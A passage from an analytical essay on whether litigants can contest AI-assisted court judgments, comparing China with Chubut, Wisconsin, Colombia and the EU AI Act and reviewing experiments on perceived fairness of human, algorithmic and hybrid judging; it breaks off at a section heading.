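Lin can offer her own research. Under the SPC's 2020 guidance on similar-case searches, a court must respond in its reasons when a party relies on one of the SPC's guiding cases. If the party relies on an ordinary judgment, the court may respond less formally, for example by explaining its view to the party. Lin could therefore give the judge three entrusted-investment cases and perhaps get an answer without learning about the ten cases the software found.

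Courts expect much more openness from the parties than they offer. In July 2026, a court in Yichang, Hubei province, checked precedents that a lawyer had submitted. Jimu News reported that one had a real web address but an invented summary of the ruling, one had a case number that did not exist, and one had the number of an unrelated criminal case. The lawyer said an assistant had compiled the material with AI, and the judge reprimanded the lawyer in open court for failing to verify it. The judge could catch these errors because the documents contained case numbers and links. Lin's lawyer would need to see the court's own list to check it in the same way.

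The Xiamen Maritime Court has gone further and requires lawyers to fully disclose their use of AI under a 2025 ruling, according to an overview by the Blavatnik School of Government. The court later issued trial guidelines on how participants in litigation may use AI. China has no equivalent national rule requiring judges to disclose their own use of AI to the parties.

### Appeal, retrial and complaint

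On appeal, Lin can argue that the money was an investment and that the first court applied the wrong law. If the intermediate court agrees, it can change the result. Because the appeal is against the judgment, it can correct the consequences of a bad label but not the label itself.

Lin also has to raise the specific issue she wants reviewed. Huang and colleagues describe Chinese appeal courts as reviewing only the claims in the appeal and any new evidence and information. If she challenges only the interest rate, the court has no general duty to check whether the software misclassified the dispute.

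A second type of argument is that the court breached procedure. Under the Civil Procedure Law, an appeal court must set a judgment aside and send the case back if the first court seriously breached statutory procedure, for example by leaving out a necessary party or unlawfully deciding in a party's absence. Undisclosed use of software is hard to fit into this rule because no procedural statute governs when judges may use it or whom they must tell.

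Retrial raises the same problem. One ground is that the court was unlawfully composed. Lin might argue that a judge who merely adopted the software's conclusion had let an outsider decide, but this ground concerns who sat on the case, and the judge did sit on it. Another ground is that the parties never cross-examined the main evidence. Lin could say this about a misleading summary of the file, but the court could reply that she had examined every document behind the summary. Even the system's log might not help, because new evidence must be sufficient to overturn the judgment, and a log showing that the software made a mistake does not prove that Lin never borrowed the money.

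Lin can also complain about the judge. A complaint could lead to discipline if, for example, the judge signed a draft without reading it. The procuratorate can also make a recommendation to the court about a judge's unlawful conduct. A complaint could in principle cover how the judge used the system, because an investigator can ask for the log. But it would not cancel Lin's debt, so she would still need an appeal or a retrial.

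### The 2022 opinion and Article 24

The SPC's 2022 opinion comes closest to addressing Lin's grievance because it bars AI from deciding in the judge's place. Lower courts have to follow the SPC's policy, and Lin could quote it in her appeal, but it gives her no remedy if a judge ignores it. The judge could violate a duty to the SPC without making the judgment invalid.

In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026), Chen Bing and Xu Qidi of Nankai University argue for closing this gap. They want parties to have guaranteed rights to know about system output that materially affects the facts found or the result, to question it, and to obtain a remedy. They also call for logs, records of human review and a way to raise objections. They would not require disclosure in every case, because the need for it depends on how much the AI affected the decision and on confidentiality. Their proposals suggest that Lin may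 not already have these rights.

Article 24 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law lets people ask for an explanation of a decision made by automated means if it has a major impact on their rights. They can also refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means.

The law binds courts, at least in principle, because it applies to state organs, a term that includes courts. It relaxes some duties where giving notice would obstruct their official work. The wording of Article 24 is a bigger obstacle for Lin. She cannot refuse the judgment as solely automated, because a judge signed it. Her request for an explanation is stronger, but the law defines automated decision-making as using a program to analyse a person's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. A search for similar cases analyses the dispute more than the person. A score for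 a suspect's flight risk fits the definition better, although an official still makes the decision.

Enforcement is also awkward. The law lets people sue an organisation that rejects their request, but Lin would be asking one court to order another to explain how it reached a judgment. She could not bring an ordinary administrative lawsuit either, because those can be brought only against administrative agencies, not courts. Even if she won, she would get an explanation of how the system processed her data, not a new judgment.

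### Has anyone in China tried?

There appears to be no publicly known Chinese case in which a party challenged the court's own use of AI. The known disputes concern AI used by the parties and their lawyers. Besides the Yichang and Xiamen cases, *In the News* (Tse, 2026) reports one in which Beijing's Tongzhou District Court found that the plaintiff's side had submitted invented precedents.

The absence of cases is weak evidence that parties are satisfied. A party who does not know that the court used software cannot object to it, and a lawyer who does know has no obvious legal ground for objecting. Chinese courts also publish only a fraction of their judgments, so such a case could exist without outsiders knowing. An objection that the court dealt with in a single sentence would also be very hard to find.

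### Is an ordinary appeal enough?

One response is that Lin does not need to see the software, because the intermediate court can examine her case afresh. That court can correct a mistaken finding that she borrowed the money, whether the mistake came from a program, an assistant or a judge. If she did borrow it, proving that the search was poor should not free her from the debt.

This argument is somewhat persuasive in China. Linna and Linna see appeals as the way for parties to scrutinise a judge's reasoning, and Chinese appeal courts can review facts as well as law. Huang and colleagues note that common-law appeal courts usually defer to the trial court on the facts. Lin would therefore have a better chance of reopening the facts in Shenzhen than in many American states.

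But an appeal is much better at catching some of the software's mistakes than others. Suppose the software left out Zhao's voice message about the restaurant's profits. Lin knows that the message exists and can see that it is missing from the judgment, so she can raise it on appeal without knowing why the judge missed it.

Lin is in a weaker position if the software searched under the wrong label. She can argue that the money was an investment, but she cannot explain to the appeal court why nine of ten supposedly similar cases went against the borrower. If the software never suggested asking Zhao whether he expected a share of the profits, she may not realise that his answer would have helped her.

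#### When both courts use the same system

An appeal also protects Lin less if the appeal judge relies on the same output. This can already happen in Shenzhen, where both the intermediate and district courts use the system, as Liu told Yicai. Pilots of the SPC's own system include both levels of court. In Shanghai, the president of an intermediate court described a system that gives judges recommendations and real-time alerts, according to China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026).

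Suppose the voice message is in the file and a judge who reads the whole file overlooks it one time in five. If two judges read independently, both overlook it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Now suppose that both start from a summary that omits the message, and each opens the full file only half the time. Each judge's chance of missing it is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6

Both then miss it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, nine times as often. The second judge has formally reviewed the case, but the review adds much less protection.

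If Lin mentions the message in her appeal, the judge will probably look for it and the difference will shrink. The shared system is therefore most dangerous when she doesn't know what to point out. It is also a serious problem when the appeal court decides from the written file alone, because she has no hearing where she could notice that the judge has misunderstood the file.

An appeal court could restore some independence by having its judges read the file before the summary, or by using a different system. But two systems trained on the same judgments may still make the same mistakes. Even a fully independent appeal would not help a party to a petty claim, who has no ordinary appeal. It also would not require anyone to fix the search before it is used in the next defendant's case.

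### The sentence a judge forgot to delete

Courts in the Argentine province of Chubut have had to decide whether reviewing the result is enough. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The case depended heavily on security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant and his car. The judge rejected the defence's argument that both were inadmissible in part IV of the judgment. The judgment included a line in Spanish just above that part: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

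The defendant's lawyer had appealed over the evidence and the sentence, not over AI, and the appeal judges noticed the leftover line themselves. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. According to the lead opinion, the judge had used a chatbot on a central question, had not disclosed it and had probably not supervised it properly, since he signed the judgment with the line still in it. The names in the text also suggested that he had given the chatbot confidential data. Nobody knew what he had asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. According to the same opinion, the court would never have discovered the use of AI without the line.

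Prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not the private deliberation behind them. Judges do not have to document the tools they used. The province's guidelines on AI are binding, but breaking them does not void a judgment unless the breach substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The case went back to a new panel of appeal judges to decide the defendant's original complaints about the evidence and the sentence.

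The second decision has strengths. The leftover line contains the word "re-edited", so the judge may have written part IV himself and asked the chatbot only to tidy it. A new trial would be expensive and would delay an answer to the defendant's main argument, that the evidence did not identify him. The tribunal is also right that judges need private space to think.

But to prove concrete harm, the defendant needs to show what the chatbot contributed, and the tribunal does not require the judge to record that. The appeal court could have asked the judge for the chatbot conversation and had another judge decide afresh whether the footage and the expert's report were admissible. That would have tested the disputed part without repeating the whole trial.

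Lin would face much the same difficulty under the 2022 opinion. Even in Chubut, where there were binding rules on AI and the judgment contained visible proof that a chatbot had been involved, the defendant had no remedy based on the AI alone.

### Judgments that fell because of invented cases

Courts have been more willing to withdraw a judgment when the error appears in its text. In a Georgia divorce case, the wife argued that an order was "void on its face" because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge. The husband responded with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order on 30 June 2025 and sent the case back, as Akron Legal News (2025) reported. The court saw signs that AI was responsible but could not establish it, and the nonexistent cases were enough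 to justify vacating the order.

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew and replaced faulty rulings in 2025 and later said that staff had used AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Correction without an appeal is quick, but it relies on the judge who made the mistake, and the two judges explained what had happened only after a senator started asking questions.

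La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases. The province's courts then adopted joint guidelines, which Lee (2026) describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. The guidelines allow judges to use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. They would therefore prohibit the Shenzhen system's main function, drafting reasons, even when the judge had already decided the outcome.

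Some American appeal courts uphold a correct result even if the lower court gave bad reasons, which lawyers call the "tipsy coachman" rule. Daily Journal's *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026), however, argues that authority fabricated by AI should be reversible error in itself. Automatic reversal would give judges a strong reason to check citations, but it would also put the winning party through further litigation over a false citation that may not have affected the result. A court could reserve automatic reversal for cases where the invented authority supported a step necessary to the result.

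These corrections all began with something a reader could check. Readers would catch fewer errors this way in China, because judgments there do not cite earlier cases as authority, so they are unlikely to find an invented precedent.

### Wisconsin: a secret score with warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant knew that a risk-assessment tool, COMPAS, had been used. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. A sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

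Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because the company that made the tool treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected to being assessed by group statistics and to the use of his sex in the assessment.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 2016. It noted that Loomis could see the scores and check whether the answers behind them were correct. He could not see how the program weighted the answers. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score could not be the determining factor, and judges had to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required sentencing reports to warn judges that:

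- the company had kept its method secret
- the scores described groups and could not identify a particular high-risk individual
- some studies had raised concerns that the tool rated minority offenders as riskier than it should
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers had not designed it for sentencing

Such warnings are better than none, but they don't give a judge a way to correct the score. A judge who reads that a rating of 8 may be too high for some defendants still does not know whether this defendant's rating should be 7 or 3. Similarly, Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his past, but he could not show that the program gave too much weight to an accurate answer.

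The requirement to give independent reasons is a useful check if the judge thinks them through before seeing the score, but a weaker one if the judge supplies them afterwards. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but Loomis could not test whether that was true.

If Wisconsin's approach applied to Lin, she would learn that the court had searched for similar cases, see all ten, and read a warning that the search might be unreliable. She would not learn how the search had selected them. The list might be enough for her, because a lawyer can read ten judgments and explain why they concern loans and not investments. A risk score is harder to contest because the defendant has nothing to read beyond the number. But *Loomis* did not deal with generated drafts, and US court guidance reported by The Washington Times (2025) only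 recommends that judges consider disclosing AI use.

### Colombia: a judge who published his questions

In January 2023 a labour court in Cartagena quoted questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a judgment. The case concerned an autistic child's medical care and the fees a health insurer could charge. According to The Paper, the judge wrote that the answers added to the judgment's reasoning and saved drafting time.

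Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024 to decide whether the judge had violated the right to due process by letting ChatGPT replace him. It concluded that he had not, because he had reached and justified his decision on legal grounds before he turned to the chatbot. The court also set out principles for future use. Judges must be transparent about what they used and where in the case they used it, check the answers, protect personal data, and not substitute AI for their own reasoning. The court told the judiciary's governing council to produce guidelines, which the council issued that December.

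Unlike Lin, the parties here could see the questions and the answers in the judgment, as could anyone else who read it. They could argue that an answer was wrong or that the judge had asked the wrong question. They could notice, for example, if all the questions pointed towards one result.

The ruling's central distinction is harder to apply. It depends on the judge deciding before using AI, as judges in Shenzhen typically do. The Constitutional Court inferred this sequence largely from the judgment, where the legal reasons came before the chatbot's answers, but that layout does not prove that the judge decided first.

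The duty of transparency also conflicts with the judge's own interest, because publishing a poor set of questions invites an appeal, while saying nothing will usually go unnoticed. An automatic record like the one Brazil requires would not depend on the judge's willingness to disclose.

### The EU: a right to an explanation, later

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system before any dispute arises. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. This would cover much of the software in Lin's case, but not purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments.

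A provider can avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk and does one of several limited jobs. One is improving the result of work a human has already completed. Another is detecting departures from earlier decisions, provided the system does not replace or influence the human's assessment without proper human review. A company selling a drafting tool might claim the first exemption because the judge has already decided, and a company selling deviation warnings might claim the second. Either claim could fail, because a draft can affect the decision and a warning is meant to make the judge reconsider. Providers that rely on an exemption must still register the system, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

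For systems that stay in the high-risk category, the Act requires logs, human oversight and notice to the people the system helps make decisions about. Article 86 also entitles those people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

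The right has limits that would matter to Lin. It applies when the court decides "on the basis of" the output, and a court might reply that the judge decided on the evidence and merely consulted the software. It covers an explanation of the system's role, which need not include the ten cases. It also does not suspend the time limit for an appeal, so an explanation that arrived on day 20 would be too late for someone who had 15 days to file. Article 86 does not specify what happens to a judgment if the explanation reveals a mistake, so national procedural law has to settle that.

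#### When do the rules apply?

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including judicial ones. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare (2026).

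Courts may have even longer to comply, since Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was for systems already in use before the high-risk rules began to apply. If it still has that meaning, a court that installs a new system in 2028 must comply at once, while one that installed its system in 2026 could have until 2030, which would give courts a reason to buy early.

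The date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Read literally, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. The more natural reading is that the right has little or no effect until December 2027, because it concerns "high-risk" systems and the provision that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. A litigant could still argue for the earlier date, because Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which already exists.

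### How the regimes compare

International bodies favour giving parties more protection than China now does, but they cannot require it. In a 2025 report on AI in judicial systems, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warned against letting AI displace human judges or weaken their independence. Her recommendations are not binding, and China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that guarantees a fair trial. In September 2026 Huang Meiling, an official of an intergovernmental body that works on private law, told a seminar organised by the SPC that parties should learn of AI's role and have a chance to challenge unreliable output. China Daily reported that another speaker, John Thomas, questioned how far judgments should disclose the use of AI.

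The table shows each regime's score on the four conditions of contestability. Adding the scores would be misleading because the later conditions depend on the earlier ones.

| Regime | Knows AI was used | Sees the output | Can argue against it before someone who can change the result | Can obtain correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No: judges have no general duty to tell her | No | Partly: she can attack the judgment on facts and law | Partly: an appeal can fix the result but not the software |
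| Wisconsin, for risk scores | Yes | Partly: the score and the answers, but not the method | Partly: she cannot test how the program weighs the answers | Weak: the sentence stands if the judge has independent reasons |
| Colombia after T-323 | Yes, if the judge obeys | Mostly: the judge must show what came from AI | Yes, through the ordinary remedies | Partly: she must show that AI replaced the judge or that the result is wrong |
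| Chubut after the 2026 ruling | No: judges need not record their tools | No | Partly: she can attack only the stated reasons | Partly: a breach of the AI rules counts only if it caused serious harm |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Yes, unless the system is exempt | Partly: an explanation of its role | Depends on national law | Depends on national law, though regulators can act against a faulty system |

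Of the five, Colombia scores best for an individual litigant, and only the EU provides for both an explanation to the person affected and action against the system itself. Colombia's score is also the least secure, because it depends on judges reporting their own use of AI. The judge in Cartagena did so voluntarily, but the appeal court in the Esquel case found out only because the judge had copied a line he should have left out.

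## Do people accept AI-assisted judgments, and does acceptance make them legitimate?

A losing party who cannot challenge the software's part in a judgment may still accept the result. Chinese officials hope that AI will lead losing parties to accept judgments. All courts depend on acceptance to some degree, because people are more likely to obey the outcome of a procedure they think is fair. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which members of the public read a short invented case and rate how fair the procedure was.

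### Measuring the human-AI fairness gap

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured the human-AI fairness gap, the amount by which people rate a machine's decision procedure as less fair than a human's. They ran two experiments in the United States, with 1,710 participants in September 2020 and 5,086 in March 2021. Every participant read about a man who lost his case. In the first experiment, he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment used only the bail case.

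The researchers randomly varied three features. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. When the algorithm decided, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either interpretable, because it followed a flowchart that let anyone work out how much each factor mattered, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated their agreement that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

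| Change to the procedure | Effect on the fairness rating, three kinds of case | Effect on the fairness rating, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The gap was clear but not large. It was about a third of the standard deviation of ratings, which the standard error in the bail experiment implies was about 1.8 points. The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, participants rated a human's decision about 1.4 points fairer in the sentencing case than in the refund case, which went to private arbitration, a difference three times the average effect of replacing the human with an algorithm.

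Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means making up for the machine's disadvantage with a hearing and an interpretable decision. In the bail experiment, these two improvements together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Participants so rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither.

However, the same improvements also raised participants' ratings of human judges. The gap between human and AI judges was about 0.65 points when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, a difference that was not statistically significant. A better AI procedure can therefore offset the gap only where the human procedure is worse to begin with, as it might be when a Chinese appeal court decides from the file alone. If a court already gives Lin a hearing before a judge, a hearing before a machine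 would not seem like an improvement.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they believed about the decision-maker. In their statistical analysis, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27.3%, its perceived failure to understand John's perspective for 12.0%, and John's lack of a voice for only 2.0%. They infer that the gap could shrink or even reverse as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate.

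That is plausible, but the researchers only measured these beliefs and did not vary them. Participants who disliked machine judging for some other reason may also have rated it as less accurate. The four beliefs also left about 30% of the gap unexplained. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions about what software can do may have changed a great deal since.

### A human signature closes the gap

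The algorithm in these experiments decided alone, whereas the judge in Lin's case kept formal authority. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about a human judge, an algorithm, or a hybrid procedure in which a human decides after consulting an algorithm's recommendation. Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in a seminar summary, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, that the researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

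The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap even when the human's review was minimal. The researchers warn that this allows "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If a court's judges only glanced at each recommendation before signing, the public might still consider it as fair as a court whose judges study every file.

Participants knew from the vignettes that the human review was brief. They may have valued having a human responsible, however little work that human did. Or they may have assumed that a judge who glances at a recommendation will notice if it is wrong, which seems too optimistic given Agudo and colleagues' experiments with wrong advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling half the participants how many of the algorithm's errors a brief review misses. Lower ratings in that group would indicate that people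 had been relying on a mistaken belief about human review.

An earlier experiment suggests that people sometimes care how much the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans to rate four procedures for policing, school admissions and refugee placement. An algorithm combined with an official who always analysed the case scored highest, and the algorithm alone scored lowest. An official who usually relied on the algorithm scored about the same as one who worked without it. More human involvement therefore improved the rating of a hybrid procedure in 2022 but not in 2026. The 2022 participants rated general procedures without knowing how any case ended, and the hybrid with less human involvement left some cases with no independent human analysis, which may have made the difference easier to notice.

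Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed hybrid and human decisions similarly. They told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved. But the study adds only a little support for the hybrid result. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error for comparing two of them was about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a difference nearly as large as the entire gap in the 2021 bail experiment.

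#### Who is not reassured

In the 2026 experiments, the hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Two earlier summaries of the project seem to disagree about race. Hermstrüwer wrote that Black participants rated the hybrid procedures as less fair than White participants did, while the Dutch law journal NJB reported that the fairness gap was significantly smaller among Black participants.

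Black liberals can have a smaller gap than White participants between their ratings of a human judge and an algorithm, even if a hybrid closes less of that gap. Suppose White participants rate the human judge 5.0, the hybrid 5.0 and the algorithm 4.4, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2. The hybrid closes the whole 0.6-point gap for White participants but only half of the 0.4-point gap for Black liberals. One possible reason is that people who distrust judges have less cause to feel reassured when a judge makes the final decision. In Virginia, judges who overrode risk scores for Black offenders tended to give longer sentences than recommended, which suggests that such distrust could be reasonable.

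### Reasons written for the loser

Courts can also make a decision more acceptable by explaining it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, on an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's degree. Either a human or an automated system decided, with one of five kinds of explanation. Applied to Lin's case, they would look like this:

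- **No reasons:** Lin must repay 500,000 yuan.
- **An empty justification:** the court decided under the applicable rules.
- **An abstract rule:** a borrower must repay if the parties agreed on a loan.
- **A counterfactual:** Lin would have won if the messages had shown that Zhao expected a share of the profits.
- **A causal explanation:** Lin lost because she wrote that Zhao would have his money back.

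Only the last two apply the rule to her. Such individual reasons made decisions seem fairer than abstract rules did. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, which narrowed the gap in perceived fairness and in some cases effectively closed it. The flowchart in the American experiments helped humans and algorithms about equally. A causal explanation states why a person lost, which spares them the effort of tracing the decision through a flowchart.

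This result matters for courts that use language models, because these models are good at writing specific, fluent explanations. The participants could not check whether the reasons were true, and Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons as stylised examples, without using a real AI system. A court could therefore gain much of the same approval with reasons that had little to do with how the judge decided. But true individual reasons would also help Lin contest the judgment, since she can dispute a claim about her chat message more easily than a statement that the court followed the rules.

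### When people have money at stake

People who read about John Smith have no personal stake in whether he goes to jail. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, gave participants a small financial stake. In each round of their game, four players received 200 points, worth €7.40, and chose how many to contribute to a shared project. Anyone who held points back had to take a penalty, but could choose whether a computer or a fifth player imposed it.

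In one version, each amount held back carried two possible penalties. A player who paid in 100 points, for example, could lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human could choose. Players rated the milder penalty fairer when the human picked it than when the computer did. Otherwise, they rated human and computer penalties about equally fair. When the size of the penalty was uncertain, players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer.

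People thus seem to credit a human, but not a machine, for mercy. However, the computer in this game followed a table or a random draw, so the result may not hold for software that weighs the facts of a case.

In an experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and a Max Planck institute, more than 200 people in Britain and Germany did tasks for money and voted on whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. Over 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants regarded the human's decisions more favourably, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. Asking litigants in advance whether they would accept AI may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will feel after losing.

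### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Rosanna Nagtegaal in which public employees thought humans were fairer at complex tasks and algorithms were fairer at simple ones. In another study, students rated an algorithm as fairer than a human committee at university admissions. *Algorithms in the court* notes that some researchers find a general preference for humans, while others find that the preference depends on the task.

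The 2020 experiment gives little reason to think that people are as comfortable with machine sentencing as with a machine deciding a refund dispute over a camera, even though the gap did not differ significantly between the two. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the prison sentence, and the comparison was so imprecise that the true difference could have been more than half a point.

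Studies also measure different things. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people about bail and sentencing. They generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. This can be consistent with the 2026 experiments, in which the hybrid procedure was as acceptable as the human one, because a person can think a procedure fair and still think less of a judge who needs help with it. The comparison with "expertise" may also have implied that the judges who used AI had less of it.

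People may respect a machine's punishments for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Perceptions of Justice* (2025) used vignettes about dog waste and fires in dry areas. Overall, participants expected punishment by AI to deter people more than the same punishment by a judge, but the effect was significant for only one of the two offences. Even for that offence, someone could expect a punishment to deter people because it seems harsh or inflexible.

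Results also depend on who is in the sample. In the study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings that Black participants gave hybrid procedures in the 2026 experiments. Distrust of courts could raise or lower support for AI, since a person might hope that software will restrain a biased judge or fear that a biased court will misuse it. Small changes in how a vignette describes the software could encourage either the hope or the fear, so neither study supports a general claim about what Black Americans think of AI in court.

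Researchers describe the same study differently. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by the law professor Ric Simmons as evidence that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach write that Simmons found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program. The survey could support both descriptions if it asked about more than fairness, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

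### Would Chinese litigants respond in the same way?

The largest of these experiments studied Americans and Germans. In the most relevant survey from China, reported in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) questioned about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They concluded that the technology could strengthen a Chinese form of "authoritarian legality", partly by helping citizens learn the law and claim their rights without relying on lawyers. *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, a summary of the research in Judicature International, also mentions smaller backlogs and cheaper ways to settle.

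Attitudes to smart courts in general may not carry over to AI-assisted judging. In 2020, smart court technology included Xiao Fa, a robot in more than a hundred courts that explained legal terms to visitors in a child's voice to calm them. Lin could welcome free legal information from the robot and still object to a program that decides which issue the judge will consider. The survey also predates the use of language models to draft judgments, and it questioned only internet users.

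More recent figures are weak evidence about China. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that 70% of the public supports auxiliary uses of AI in the justice system, but only 2% highly trust language models with key decisions. They compiled their figures from many surveys, including American opinion polls, so these percentages do not describe Chinese litigants. They also report trust of only 35% for judicial decision support, but their table describes this as trust in the judicial system, and people can distrust courts for reasons unrelated to software.

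Zhang and Xu suggest that Chinese culture values consistency more than American culture does, and they mention Shenzhen's large-scale use of language models. But court officials chose to use the models, so this doesn't show what the parties wanted.

There are better reasons to expect a different response in China. According to research cited by Chen and colleagues, people resent being denied a voice more where they expect one. Papagianneas and Junius write that Chinese litigants have traditionally judged fairness more by outcomes than by procedure. If that is still true, a hearing might improve ratings less in China than in the United States, and evidence of accuracy might improve them more. The gap between ratings of human and machine judges could be larger or smaller, depending on how much litigants trust their human judges.

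Even identical ratings could mean different things. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" are interpreted in fundamentally different ways. For example, an American litigant might rate a court 5 out of 7 because it listened, while a Chinese litigant might give the same rating because the court treated everyone alike.

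The finding about hybrid procedures is still the one most worth testing in China, because these procedures match the SPC's rules, which require a human decision but no set amount of human work. Researchers could give Chinese participants a case like Lin's and vary how long the judge spent on the file. They could also ask real litigants, including people who have lost a case.

### When is acceptance evidence?

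Suppose Chinese litigants did accept AI-assisted judgments. Their acceptance would be evidence that the procedure is sound only if people were less likely to accept an unsound one. In terms of odds:

odds that the procedure is sound, given acceptance = odds beforehand × (chance that people accept a sound procedure ÷ chance that they accept an unsound one)

Suppose an observer thinks a court's judges are equally likely to review AI output properly or merely glance at it. If 80% of people would accept the procedure when the review is proper and 40% would accept it when judges only glance, then learning that a randomly chosen person accepts it should raise the observer's confidence that the review is proper from 50% to 67%. If 80% would accept it either way, the observer's confidence should stay at 50%.

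The 2026 experiments suggest that most people's acceptance is close to the second case, at least in regard to how hard the judge works. If so, high approval would be poor evidence that human review is effective, even if the survey were excellent. Likewise, participants in the 2020 and 2021 studies rated the algorithm as less fair even though the text described it as highly accurate, so their disapproval does not establish that it was a worse judge.

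Acceptance might also matter as consent, which could give a court authority and not just show that the court deserves it. A court that most people reject has to rely more on coercion, and Chen and colleagues suggest that citizens' views of fairness may be worth respecting for their own sake. But consent carries little weight when people don't know what they are agreeing to or cannot refuse. Lin does not know that software chose the ten cases, and the SPC's 2022 opinion gives her no clear way to refuse the software. The participants in vignette experiments knew about the algorithm, but they were accepting its use in John Smith's case, not their own.

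Chen and colleagues recognise a related danger, which they call "false consciousness", that people may believe a robot judge is fair when it is not. They acknowledge that a court could exploit their idea of offsetting, for instance by holding long hearings that never affect the result.

### If the decision is persuasive and accurate

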